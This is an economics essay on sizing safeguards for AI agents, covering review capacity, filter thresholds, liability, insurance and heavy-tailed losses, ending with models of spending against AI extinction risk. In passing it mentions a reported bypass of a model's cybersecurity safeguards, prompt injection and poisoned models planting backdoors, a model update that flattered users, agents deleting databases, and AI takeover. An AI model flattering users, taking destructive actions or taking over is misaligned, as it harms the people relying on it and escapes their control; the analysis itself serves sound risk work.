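Overestimating the cost of a miss is less expensive here than underestimating it. A firm that assumes a miss costs $1,990 when it costs $190 pays about $110 a day more than it needs to (the rounded figures in the table suggest $120), while the opposite mistake adds $580 a day. If the firm can't tell which of the three costs is right, a capacity of 166 wastes at most $250 a day, whereas a capacity of 133 could waste nearly $7,900. So a firm that is unsure of the cost of a miss has a good reason to choose more capacity, as long as need follows a bell curve and spare slots are cheap.

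Errors in the estimated cost of a miss matter more for a filter. If a false alarm costs $10, the same three miss costs give blocking thresholds of 5%, 0.5% and 0.05%, so a tenfold error in the cost of a miss produces a tenfold error in the threshold. The number of extra false alarms depends on how many harmless actions score between the correct threshold and the mistaken one. If the filter struggles to tell dangerous requests from similar harmless ones, that could be most of the work in a field. Anthropic's treatment of biology at the launch of Fable 5 looks like an example. The company believed that a miss could be catastrophic and that its classifier could not yet reliably distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones, so it blocked nearly everything.

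### Whose costs count

A missed review costs the firm $190. Suppose it also costs the firm's customers $1,800, for example because the agent exposes their data and they have no practical way to claim compensation. The full cost is then $1,990. The firm, counting only its own losses, would choose a capacity of 133, while a planner who counted everyone's losses would choose 152. Raising capacity from 133 to 152 would cost the firm about $110 a day and save its customers about $690 a day. Both the firm and the planner apply the newsvendor rule correctly, but they use different values for the cost of too little capacity.

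Contracts can widen the gap between those who set the safeguards and those who bear the losses. AI providers often disclaim liability for consequential damages, as Xu and colleagues note, which leaves the loss with the user. The company that trains the model and sets its filters may therefore bear little of the damage when a customer's agent deletes a database, though its reputation could still suffer.

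Bankruptcy limits what even a fully liable company can lose. If a company worth $2 million has an AI agent with a 1% chance each year of doing $50 million of damage to other people, the expected harm is $500,000 a year. A safeguard that prevented this harm for $100,000 a year would be well worth it for society. But the company can lose only its $2 million, so its own expected loss is $20,000 a year and it would turn the safeguard down. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. The cap doesn't affect decisions about small mishaps, which the company can pay for in full. It makes the company underestimate the cost of too little protection when a single failure could be very large, especially if the company has few assets.

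Insurance can help if the premium depends on what the agent does. A customer who pays a flat premium gets no discount for adding a checkpoint. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, a flat premium also overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 per task and gave some financial firms a hidden subsidy of up to $55,000. Accurate premiums alone moved the worst losses to the insurer without reducing them. Those losses fell only when the information used to set premiums also triggered reviews.

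Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build the difference between private and social costs into a model of the whole economy. A firm uses AI for a task when doing so costs less than paying a person. It checks the result only if checking costs less than a verification budget, B. The cost of checking is

wage × time until the outcome is known ÷ human experience.

A short program may take minutes to check. A plan whose faults take years to appear is far more expensive to check, and no reasonable budget may cover it. As AI becomes cheaper, more tasks become worth automating, but human experience doesn't grow at the same pace, so a growing share of the work goes out unchecked. Each firm keeps the gains from this and passes much of the risk to others. The model measures the resulting harm as

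(1 − alignment) × (1 − share of work checked) × amount of AI work,

where alignment runs from 0 to 1 and describes how well the AI does what people intend. With invented numbers, 1,000 units of AI work at an alignment of 0.9, of which firms check 60%, produce 0.1 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 40 units of harmful output. Checking 80% would halve that to 20, but if firms doubled their use of AI at the same time, it would return to 40.

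Catalini and colleagues want liability rules to put a price on this gap between private and social costs, which economists call a wedge, so that firms that deploy unchecked work pay for the risk they create. In the model, liability and insurance act through B, because a firm that expects to pay for failures has a reason to spend more on checking. The argument is theoretical and gives no figure for the wedge. The proposal also depends on courts or insurers that can trace a harm to its source, and the bankruptcy cap applies to any liability they impose.

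Private firms don't necessarily choose too little protection, because false alarms also harm people outside the firm. When a filter turns away a researcher who is working on a treatment, the developer loses a little revenue and goodwill, but patients may lose much more. If such harms are large enough, society's critical ratio is lower than the firm's.

A developer's losses from a miss can also far exceed the damage the miss does. After Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, the US government imposed export controls on the model. Anthropic suspended access for everyone from 12 June to 1 July because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic said the method had exposed no capability that weaker models lacked. If so, the direct harm was close to zero, yet the company lost nearly three weeks of sales of the model. After an episode like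 this, a developer may well block more requests than outsiders' losses alone would justify.

### Where to put the ratio

If the parties agree on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, an engineer building a filter can apply that ratio during training or afterwards. The engineer can train the model to treat a miss as, say, 99 times worse than a false alarm, or train it to weigh both errors equally and then apply the ratio to its predictions. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) found that building the ratio into training did worse, even though this trains the model on the real objective.

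They tried both methods on diagnosing disease from chest X-rays, where missing a case of pneumonia is far more serious than a needless follow-up, and on recognising objects in CIFAR, a standard collection of small photographs. In each test they gave one category 99 times the weight of any other and repeated the training five times. They judged both methods by the weighted objective, which should have favoured the model trained on it.

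Training without weights and adjusting afterwards gave a better average score every time. The weighted error was 7% lower for pneumonia, 27% lower for pictures of cats and 15% lower for maple trees. Final decisions improved less, because a somewhat better probability often leads to the same decision. They improved by about 6% for pneumonia, by 1% or less for the photographs, and not at all for two of the other chest conditions.

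The explanation is that a model has to learn to tell cases apart as well as choose an answer, and heavy weights weaken the reward for learning. Under a 99-to-1 weighting, if q is the real chance of pneumonia, the output that minimises the weighted error is

99q/(99q + 1 − q).

With this weighting, the best output is 92% for a patient with a 10% chance of pneumonia and 99% for one with a 50% chance. These outputs are so close that training does little to teach the model to distinguish the two patients. Without weights, the best outputs are 10% and 50%, so training does much more to teach the difference. The engineer can then apply the 99-to-1 ratio after training by acting on any probability above 1%.

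Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weighted training might work better on some problems, since it increases the reward for learning about very unlikely cases. They tested image recognition, not safeguards for AI agents, so a developer would need to repeat the comparison on its own filter. If the result carries over, training without weights suits cases where the cost ratio is uncertain and disputed. The filter outputs a probability, and anyone who revises the cost of a miss can move the threshold without retraining the model. A bank could block at 0.1% and a games studio at 5% using the same filter, if its probabilities are accurate at both levels.

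## Are the losses from AI failures heavy-tailed?

The $190 cost of a missed review in the earlier examples is an average over many mishaps, most of them cheap. A firm would normally estimate that figure by averaging its past losses. This works badly if losses are heavy-tailed, because a few extreme losses can then dominate the average. There is no data yet on whether losses from AI failures are heavy-tailed. The closest field with losses recorded in money is cyberattacks and other computer incidents, where losses are mostly heavy-tailed.

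### The tail index

The standard model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution. If m is the smallest possible loss, the probability that a loss exceeds x is

(m/x)^α,

where α is the tail index. A loss ten times as large is 10^α times as rare, so a lower index means a heavier tail. The average loss is αm/(α − 1) if α is above 1, and infinite otherwise. (The variance, a measure of spread, is infinite if α is 2 or less.)

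If α is 1, the average loss is infinite. Losses between $10,000 and $100,000 are a tenth as common as losses between $1,000 and $10,000 but ten times as large, so both ranges add the same amount to the average. Each further tenfold range adds that amount again, and the ranges continue without limit.

The table takes $1,000 as the smallest loss.

| Tail index | Median loss | Average loss | A loss ten times as large is rarer by a factor of |
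| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | $1,260 | $1,500 | 1,000 |
| 1.5 | $1,590 | $3,000 | 32 |
| 1.1 | $1,880 | $11,000 | 13 |
| 0.7 | $2,690 | infinite | 5 |

The medians are fairly close together, so a firm can't tell from its typical losses which row it is in. Its average loss can also be misleading. With a tail index of 1.1, half of the $11,000 average comes from losses above $1 million, but only about one loss in 2,000 is that large. A firm with 100 losses on record has a 95% chance of having had none that large. Across firms with no such loss, recorded losses would average about $5,500, half the true figure. The other 5% of firms would usually overestimate the average, since a single $1 million loss adds $10,000 to an average of 100 losses.

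If the tail index is 1 or less, collecting more data doesn't bring the average loss closer to a stable value. With an index of 0.7, a record ten times as long typically has an average about 2.7 times as high.

Real losses are finite. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) points out that nobody can be sure a real data set came from an infinite-mean process, and that modellers can avoid an infinite mean by cutting off the tail. But the average then depends largely on where they cut it. With a tail index of 0.7 and a smallest loss of $1,000, capping losses at $1 billion gives an average of about $208,000, and capping them at $10 billion gives about $417,000. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, treats the average as insufficient and adds a "stressed loss", the cost of a severe but plausible scenario, which can be estimated without a probability.

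### What the AI records show

The most direct evidence on AI agents comes from *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on how insurers could cover them. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, compiled the figures. From 2023 to 2025, the company's index of AI incidents grew by about 100% a year and its index of usage by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80%, although the incident index nearly quadrupled.

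The incident index is a rough measure that combines news reports, lawsuits, and figures from OpenAI and Anthropic on the content and accounts they acted against, so it counts allegations and thwarted misuse alongside actual harm. It has only three annual data points, some of the 2023 data are missing, and companies have reasons not to disclose their failures. The fall still appears in 44 of the 45 versions that leave out one or two of the data series, which suggests that it doesn't depend on any single source. But the only comparison within one company is less encouraging. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by about 12%. Better detection may explain part of the difference.

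But the largest losses seem to be growing. In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot gave a customer a false refund policy, which the airline later had to honour. By 2025, the Minnesota solar company Wolf River Electric was suing Google over false claims in Google's AI search results, which had allegedly cost the solar company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Trout and colleagues expect that wrongful-death suits over AI systems could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars. A fivefold rise in the average loss per incident would cancel out the 80% fall in frequency.

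A handful of cases can't establish that the tail has become heavier, and a lawsuit is not a measured loss. The largest loss also tends to grow with the number of incidents, even if the distribution never changes. With a tail index of 1, four times as many incidents typically make the largest loss four times as large. The examples are therefore compatible with an unchanged tail. Trout and colleagues write that losses "could become heavy-tailed" if little is done about the extremes, and that their ratio doesn't show how losses are distributed.

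Public incident databases contain far more cases, but they mostly collect news reports. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that the number of such reports depends on how often people report incidents, how widely they use AI, and how often each use does harm. The databases favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English. The harm they record is a lower bound on the total.

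Even the unit of counting is unclear. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among US users. They found two entries for 2024, covering two cases, and 12 entries for 2025, covering between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Nearly all of the increase in cases comes from a few entries that describe a broad problem instead of a single event. Entries rose sixfold and cases at least 5,000-fold, but neither increase shows that individual conversations became more dangerous.

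*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) uses the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, to describe how unevenly severity is distributed among recorded incidents within each type of harm. Severity was most concentrated in political and physical harms. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) extends the method to 1,498 incidents from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology database, where environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms ranked highest.

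These results may help a regulator decide which types of harm to examine first, but they can't be used to estimate a tail index because the severities are ranks, such as minor, moderate and severe. Ranks are used partly because reliable figures don't exist. Vei and colleagues note that curators often rate the same incident differently. A scale with a top grade also hides how large the worst losses are, because a $10 million loss and a $10 billion loss can both count as "severe".

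### The evidence from cyber losses

Researchers have estimated tail indices for cyber losses many times. Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021) did so in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, using a commercial database of 132,126 events from 2008 to 2020. For malicious data breaches, the average loss was $24.9 million and the median was $0.53 million. The tail index was below 1 for nearly every type of event and every industry, which implies that the underlying loss distributions have infinite means.

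They used Hill's estimator, which is calculated from only the largest losses. Each of these is divided by the next loss below the group, and the tail index is one divided by the average logarithm of the resulting ratios. In an invented example, a firm's four largest losses are $30 million, $4 million, $2 million and $1.5 million, and the fifth is $1 million. The logarithms of 30, 4, 2 and 1.5 average 1.47, so the estimated index is 0.68. Without the $30 million loss, the estimate is 1.21. Because an index of 1 or less implies an infinite average loss, that single event makes the average appear infinite.

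Real studies use many more losses, but the choice of method still matters. Statisticians have proposed more than a hundred estimators of the tail index, and *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (2022) links the choice of model to mispriced insurance. The data are also selective. Malavasi and colleagues could use only 3,792 of their events, under 3%, because the other records lacked a monetary loss or company details. If larger losses are more likely to become public, the tail can look heavier than it is.

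Most other data sets give similar results. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024), a review, cites studies by the insurance economist Martin Eling and co-authors that estimate the tail index for cyber losses at 0.6 to 0.7. It reports 0.7 to 1.2 for banks' operational losses, such as those from fraud and failed processes.

The newest estimate comes from *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026), which found more than 150 events in insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 that each hit several organisations at once. It fitted a Pareto distribution to their sizes and estimated a tail index of 0.74, which means an event ten times as large is about 5.5 times as rare. Size here means the number of victims, weighted by year, and the cost per victim may fall in larger events. A lognormal distribution, which unlike this Pareto distribution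 has a finite average, fitted the data about as well. The Pareto model implies that an event 100 times the size of the 2023 MOVEit breach (an attack through file-transfer software) would happen about once in 206 years. That figure is very uncertain, because its standard deviation was 621 years when the calculation was repeated on resampled data.

Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022), in *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, analysed more than 200,000 complaints to the French Gendarmerie, mostly from individuals and smaller firms. Unlike the other studies, they found a heavy tail with a finite average. The findings needn't conflict, since a household or a small shop has much less to lose than a multinational. Defenders may also be able to make the tail less heavy. *Designing Organizations for Cyber Security Resilience* (2016) followed 60,767 security incidents at one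 large organisation and found that the effort needed to resolve them had a heavy tail, which became less extreme over six years.

AI failures and cyber incidents appear to cause similar types of loss. Xu and colleagues, whose method for pricing AI agents was described earlier, matched all but one of 10,037 public cyber incidents to at least one type of loss in their model. They used the match only to check their categories, and explicitly did not use cyber records to estimate how often AI agents fail. The typical cyber loss is also changing fast. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance think tank, reports that the median annual loss from a breach rose from $190,000 to nearly $3 million in 15 years.

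The causes differ more. Trout and colleagues point out that an attacker can redirect an AI agent, but not a firewall, with a sentence in plain English. Employees can be tricked too, but unlike them, agents can all be updated at the same moment. An agent can also do serious damage with no attacker involved. But a firm can restrict an agent's access, and an agent that can reach only scratch files can't delete the customer database. The tail index for a tightly restricted agent could therefore be much higher than for cyber losses in general. For an agent with broad access, an index near or below 1 is plausible enough to plan for, but a firm couldn't safely copy a number from the cyber studies.

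### Losses that arrive together

Total losses can be heavy-tailed even if each individual loss is small, provided that many happen at once. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a flaw in one model can reach thousands of businesses on the same day. In 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later after users found that the model flattered them and could reinforce delusions.

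Trout and colleagues also write that this danger is limited because each provider has several families of models that fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a second provider's model ready as a backup. A backup helps when a model goes offline, but it is much less useful against a flaw nobody has noticed or an attack that works on every provider's models. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks, including malicious instructions that spread from agent to agent, but Trout and colleagues knew of none that had caused a major loss.

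Insurers pool many customers so that the average loss becomes predictable, but pooling doesn't help against a failure that hits them all, such as the faulty model update in the previous section. The reinsurer Gen Re gives the example of a hypothetical insurer that has 10,000 customers and collects $150 million a year in premiums. In an ordinary year, 200 customers claim an average of $250,000 each, or $50 million in total. But 4,000 of the customers use the same AI coding assistant. If someone poisons its underlying model so that it adds a backdoor to their software, and each of the 4,000 claims the policy maximum of $2 million, the insurer owes $8 billion, or about 53 years of premiums.

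The $8 billion is an upper limit rather than a forecast. Gen Re argues that nobody can assign a probability to such an event because it has never happened at scale. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), which applies insurance mathematics to AI subscriptions, similarly concludes that without loss data on AI catastrophes, modellers can only draw on events such as cloud outages and faulty software releases.

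A very heavy tail can defeat pooling even when losses are independent. Suppose two firms agree to split their losses equally. Either firm's loss can now give both of them a huge bill, which doubles the chance. But the loss has to be twice as large to produce the same bill, and such a loss is 2^α times as rare. Overall, the chance of a huge bill changes by a factor of

2/2^α.

Sharing halves the chance when the tail index is 2, makes no difference when it is 1, and raises the chance by about 23% when it is 0.7.

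Insurers have responded by refusing to cover some failures of model providers and by limiting AI policies to tens of millions of dollars. In Gen Re's example, an insurer with 4,000 customers reduces its maximum payout from $8 billion to $400 million by limiting coverage of shared software failures to $100,000 per customer. The limit does not reduce the damage, so the customers would bear up to $7.6 billion themselves.

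## What does a heavy tail do to the rule?

The newsvendor rule combines two inputs, the distribution of need and the cost of a miss, and either can have a heavy tail. If need has a heavy tail, the best capacity is usually larger and depends much more on the costs. If the cost of a miss has one, it may have no stable average, and the rule can fail to give a usable answer.

### A heavy-tailed workload

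In the bell-curve example, the firm with coding agents needs 100 reviews a day on average, with a standard deviation of 20. Suppose the need instead follows a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 50 and a tail index of 2. The mean is still 100, but the chance that a day needs more than q reviews is now (50/q)². The firm should add slots until this chance falls to cₒ/(cᵤ + cₒ), which gives

q = 50 × √((cᵤ + cₒ)/cₒ).

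The table compares the two workloads when an idle slot costs $10. The last two columns show the average daily cost if the need actually follows a Pareto distribution.

| Cost of a missed review | Best capacity, bell curve | Best capacity, Pareto | Daily cost at bell-curve capacity | Daily cost at Pareto capacity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $190 | 133 | 224 | $4,090 | $3,470 |
| $1,990 | 152 | 707 | $33,400 | $13,100 |
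| $19,990 | 166 | 2,236 | $302,000 | $43,700 |

With a tail index of 2, raising the cost of a miss about tenfold multiplies the capacity by √10, or about 3.2, instead of adding 14 to 19 slots. For a tail index of α, the multiplier is 10^(1/α), which is about 4.6 at α = 1.5 and 8.1 at α = 1.1.

A wrong estimate of the cost of a miss therefore does much more damage. A firm that assumes $190 when the truth is $1,990 now loses about $10,400 a day, compared with $580 under the bell curve. Assuming $1,990 when the truth is $190 is still the smaller mistake, but it now costs about $3,300 a day instead of $110.

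A capacity of 2,236 reviews is probably absurd for a firm whose median day needs 71. A fleet that takes 1,000 actions a day never needs more than 1,000 reviews. The firm could also pause its agents on a bad day. If running the agents earns less than $43,700 a day before these costs, the firm should pause them or not run them at all.

Heavy-tailed demand does occur in ordinary business, though. Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018), in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*, cite a study that estimated the tail index for book sales on Amazon at about 1.2. A fleet of agents could plausibly produce something similar, for example if a faulty update made all of them attempt risky actions on the same day.

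### Trusting only the mean and the spread

A firm may not know whether its workload is closer to the bell curve or to the Pareto distribution. In 1958, Herbert Scarf worked out what to do if the buyer knows only the mean m and the standard deviation s. For each capacity, Scarf found the distribution with that mean and standard deviation that makes the expected cost highest, and then chose the capacity for which this worst cost is lowest:

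q = m + (s/2) × (√(cᵤ/cₒ) − √(cₒ/cᵤ)).

With m = 100, s = 20 and a missed review costing $190, Scarf's rule gives a capacity of 141 reviews a day. Under the worst distribution for that capacity, the firm needs about 95 reviews on 95% of days and about 187 on the other 5%. The capacity is halfway between those two numbers.

The next table compares Scarf's capacity with the bell-curve capacity. The saving is the difference between their costs, each calculated under the distribution that is worst for that capacity.

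| Cost of a missed review | Scarf's capacity | Extra daily cost if the bell curve is right | Daily saving in the worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $190 | 141 | $29 | $17 |
| $1,990 | 240 | $825 | $1,440 |
| $19,990 | 547 | $3,760 | $21,400 |

At $190 it hardly matters which capacity the firm picks. At $19,990, Scarf's rule is an expensive insurance policy with a large payout.

Planning for the worst case can mean buying no protection. If misses cost little, the worst case is that the firm pays for slots nobody needs. In this example, the rule sets capacity to zero when the critical ratio is below about 4%. If the standard deviation were as large as the mean, that threshold would be 50%.

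Critics have called Scarf's rule too conservative because real demand never has just two values. Das and colleagues reply that the capacity matters more than the distribution that produced it, and that the same capacity is also best for a much more natural distribution, a Student's t with two degrees of freedom, censored so that low values become zero. This distribution looks roughly like a bell curve in the middle, but it has a tail index of 2 and infinite variance. In the example, its 95% quantile is 141, exactly the capacity Scarf's rule prescribes. So a firm that estimates the standard deviation of demand at 20 and then plans for the worst case is acting as if the standard deviation were infinite.

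Das and colleagues extend this to buyers who know the mean and the average of D^α, where D is the need and α is any number above 1. (With α = 2, this is the information Scarf used.) At critical ratios close to 1, the worst-case capacity is also best for a distribution with tail index α. Knowing the average of a higher power gives a less extreme answer. In one test, where demand was lognormal with a mean and standard deviation of 50 and the critical ratio was 0.99998, the best order was about 1,080. Scarf's formula gives about 5,640, while knowing the average fifth power gives about 1,390. But a few very large observations largely determine the average fifth power, so a firm with a heavy-tailed workload is unlikely to know it.

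They also tested what happens when demand does not quite follow a familiar distribution. They mixed the heavy-tailed distribution for which the worst-case order is best into each of the exponential, lognormal and Pareto distributions, and calculated how large its share must be before the worst-case order beats the order that ignores it. The required share fell rapidly towards zero as the critical ratio approached 1. For the firm with the coding agents, the same calculation gives a share of about 62% when a missed review costs $190, 36% at $1,990 and 15% at $19,990.

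This test favours the worst-case order, because the contaminating distribution is the one that suits that order best. A firm can still use the test to decide. If its misses are very expensive, it can prefer Scarf's capacity even when it is fairly confident in the bell curve.

### When the variance is infinite

Scarf's formula requires a finite standard deviation, and a Pareto distribution with an index of 2 or less doesn't have one. The firm can always calculate a standard deviation from its records of such losses, but the result will tend to grow as the records get longer.

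*Distribution-free expectation operators for robust pricing and stocking with heavy-tailed demand* (Kleer, van Leeuwaarden and Verseveldt, 2024) shows that a heavier tail can reduce the best capacity. The paper measures spread by the average of |D − m|^p, which is the variance when p = 2 and can be finite for p between 1 and 2 even when the variance is infinite. Lowering p allows heavier tails. As p fell, the worst-case cost always rose, but the best capacity rose at first and then fell back towards the mean. When a shortage cost ten times as much as a surplus, capacity started to fall at a p of about 2.5. At higher cost ratios, the tail had to be heavier before capacity started to fall.

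Pareto workloads show the same pattern. All four in this table have a mean of 100, and a missed review costs $190.

| Tail index | Median day | Best capacity | Average daily cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 84 | 181 | $1,710 |
| 2 | 71 | 224 | $3,470 |
| 1.5 | 53 | 246 | $6,370 |
| 1.1 | 17 | 138 | $14,230 |

At an index of 1.1, most of the average comes from rare days so extreme that covering them isn't worth the price. The firm does best to provide enough capacity for ordinary days and accept the damage on the extreme ones. It then has little more capacity than under the bell curve, but its cost is about 35 times as high. The remaining risk can therefore be large even when the best capacity is modest. A firm in this position needs something other than reviewers, such as tighter access limits or a way of stopping all its agents at once.

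### A heavy tail in the losses

If losses have a tail index of 1 or less, as in many estimates for cyber losses, the average loss from a miss is infinite. The critical ratio is then 1, and the firm should provide enough capacity for every possible day. That means 160 slots with the five-row table of daily need, but no capacity is enough with the bell curve or the Pareto workload. Likewise, a filter should block every action that has any chance of being harmful.

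An infinite average loss also makes it impossible to compare safeguards by expected cost. Suppose two safeguards have the same price, but one would prevent 10% of the losses and the other 90%. The second is better, but the expected cost is infinite with either one because the remaining losses still have an infinite average.

A real firm would cap the possible loss, but the best capacity then depends on the cap. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that losses have a minimum of $1,000 and a tail index of 0.7, and that one unreviewed action in 100 causes such a loss. Raising the cap from $1 billion to $10 billion raises the average cost of an unreviewed action from $2,080 to $4,170. The best capacity then rises from 152 to 156 under the bell curve, and from 721 to 1,021 under the Pareto workload. Nobody knows the cost of a miss, and that uncertainty affects the best capacity much more when the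 workload is heavy-tailed.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Economists have argued over infinite expected losses mostly in the context of climate change. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) proved what he called the dismal theorem, which concerns how much people should give up today for one more unit of consumption in the future.

An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people when they are poor. The usual assumption is that its value is proportional to C^(−θ), where C is consumption and θ measures risk aversion. With θ = 2, a tenfold fall in consumption makes an extra unit 100 times as valuable.

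The other ingredient is uncertainty about the probabilities. Suppose future growth follows a bell curve whose spread people can only estimate from limited data. Averaging over all the spreads that fit the data turns the bell curve into a Student's t distribution, which has a heavier tail. Because growth compounds, this tail applies to the logarithm of consumption, and the probability of each further tenfold fall shrinks too slowly to offset the rising value of an extra unit of consumption. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of consumption falling by k factors of ten is proportional to 1/k³. A hundredfold fall is then an eighth as likely as a tenfold one, but an extra unit is worth 100 times as much. A thousandfold fall is about 0.3 times as likely as a hundredfold one, and an extra unit is again worth 100 times as much. Each further tenfold fall adds more to the average value of an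 extra unit than the one before, so the average is infinite. More data would make the tail thinner, but no finite amount would make the average finite.

Taken literally, the theorem means that people should sacrifice almost everything today to have slightly more in the worst futures. Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agrees that the choice of distribution matters but objects that the theorem holds only under conditions that many uncertain situations don't meet. The theorem requires both a tail that thins too slowly and a value of consumption that rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. If either condition fails, the average is finite.

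That is correct, but a finite average can still be useless. In the illustration, the sum is finite if consumption can't fall below a thousandth of today's level. If the floor is a ten-thousandth instead, the sum is about 40 times larger, and no evidence could settle which floor is right. Weitzman had already included a bound in his model, linked to the value people place on survival, and found that the result depends heavily on it. Replying to critics, Weitzman (2011) said he was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to the mathematical details. The basic idea is to compare how fast probabilities fall with how fast damages rise. If the two rates are close, that is enough to make a cost-benefit calculation unreliable.

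Nordhaus is right that Weitzman's theorem doesn't rule out cost-benefit analysis in general. But Weitzman's warning still applies to anyone who makes an infinite expected loss finite by adding a limit and then trusts the answer.

### Repairs

Capping the loss is the simplest repair, but the heavier the tail, the more the average loss depends on where the cap is set. With a tail index of 1.1 and a minimum loss of $1,000, raising the cap from $1 billion to $10 billion increases the average loss only from about $8,500 to $9,000. With an index of 0.7, the same change doubles the average. The choice of cap therefore matters most when the index is 1 or below, where the average loss would be infinite without a cap.

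Another fix is to bound utility, so that all losses beyond some point count as about equally bad. A bankrupt company may not care whether it owes $50 million or $500 million. Safeguards can then be compared again, because each has a finite benefit, which is larger if the safeguard makes ruin less likely. But someone has to decide how bad ruin is compared with an ordinary loss, and the choice of safeguard often depends on that judgment.

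A third approach replaces the overall average with a measure of the bad cases. Value at risk is a quantile of the loss, such as the amount that losses stay below 99% of the time. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) proves that choosing by value at risk is equivalent to picking a suitable set of cases that together have 99% probability and preparing for the worst one among them. The rule therefore ignores anything outside the set, however bad it is.

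Conditional value at risk takes account of those cases by averaging them. With a 99% quantile, it is the average of the worst 1% of losses. For a Pareto distribution it is easy to calculate, since the losses above a quantile follow another Pareto distribution with the same tail index and that quantile as its minimum. Their average is

α/(α − 1) × the quantile.

An index of 3 gives a multiple of 1.5, an index of 1.5 gives a multiple of 3, and an index of 1.1 gives a multiple of 11. Two firms could both have a 99% quantile of $1 million, but the worst 1% of losses would average $3 million at the firm with an index of 1.5 and $11 million at the firm with an index of 1.1.

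The newsvendor rule already contains this measure, because the best capacity is a quantile of need but its cost depends on the average need on days that exceed that quantile. For the Pareto workloads above, the average daily cost is $10 × (α/(α − 1) × q − 100). Das and colleagues show that the same multiple, α/(α − 1), governs their worst-case rule as the critical ratio approaches 1.

Conditional value at risk is still infinite when the tail index is 1 or less, so it doesn't help in the hardest cases. When the index is just above 1, conditional value at risk is as hard to estimate as the overall average. For example, at an index of 1.1, the average loss beyond the quantile is 11 times the quantile, but half of those losses are less than 1.9 times the quantile.

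### How much to spend against an AI catastrophe

The largest loss in this field is human extinction, and economists who put a value on it have to bound that value somehow. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider a planner who can accept an AI takeover that either kills everyone immediately or raises economic growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. The utility of consumption is

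(C^(1 − θ) − 1)/(1 − θ),

or the logarithm of C when θ = 1, and it drops to zero at extinction. With a discount rate of 3%, the highest acceptable risk of extinction is as follows.

| Risk aversion θ | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
| --- | --- |
| 0.7 | anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

When θ is 0.7, the good future has infinite value, so the planner would accept almost any risk to reach it. This is the reverse of Weitzman's problem, in which the expected loss is infinite. When θ is above 1, utility can never exceed 1/(θ − 1), so people who are already well off have little left to gain. Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5, which fits most of the estimates they cite for individuals, but they warn that such estimates may not describe how humanity should treat existential risk.

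The low figures also depend on a less visible choice about how far today's consumption is above the level at which life would be worth no more than death. The results imply that it is about 47,000 times that level. If the multiple were 100, the acceptable risk at θ = 1.5 would be about 6% instead of 0.28%. That is still far below 45%, so the direction of the result doesn't change, but the estimate is too sensitive to the multiple for the second decimal place to mean much.

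In slides, Jones (2025) reports the same sensitivity for growth of 10% a year. The acceptable one-time risk is 33% with logarithmic utility and 2% or less when risk aversion is 2 or 3. But if AI also halved mortality, the acceptable risk would be about 25% even with risk aversion of 3. The benefits no longer level off in the same way, because richer people gain little from another television but a great deal from a longer life.

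*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates how much to spend on reducing the risk if AI development goes ahead anyway. It bounds the loss by valuing each life at roughly $10 million, the figure US agencies use. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person. The baseline model has a 1% risk of extinction, realised after ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. In this model, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, even with no value placed on future generations.

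| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
| --- | --- |
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| At most 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Life valued at $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Counting a future generation triples the value at stake but less than doubles the spending, because Jones assumes that the risk removed by each additional dollar falls exponentially. That assumption limits the effect of the stakes much as the thin tail of the bell curve limits the effect of the cost of a miss. If safety research produced rare breakthroughs instead of steadily diminishing returns, the answer could be quite different.

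Spending is not always worthwhile in the model. As an approximation, the best amount is zero when

effectiveness × years × willingness to pay < 1,

where effectiveness is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, and willingness to pay is the value of removing all of it, in years of GDP. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the risk of extinction were 0.1% instead of 1%, the result would be 0.3, and the best policy would be to spend nothing.

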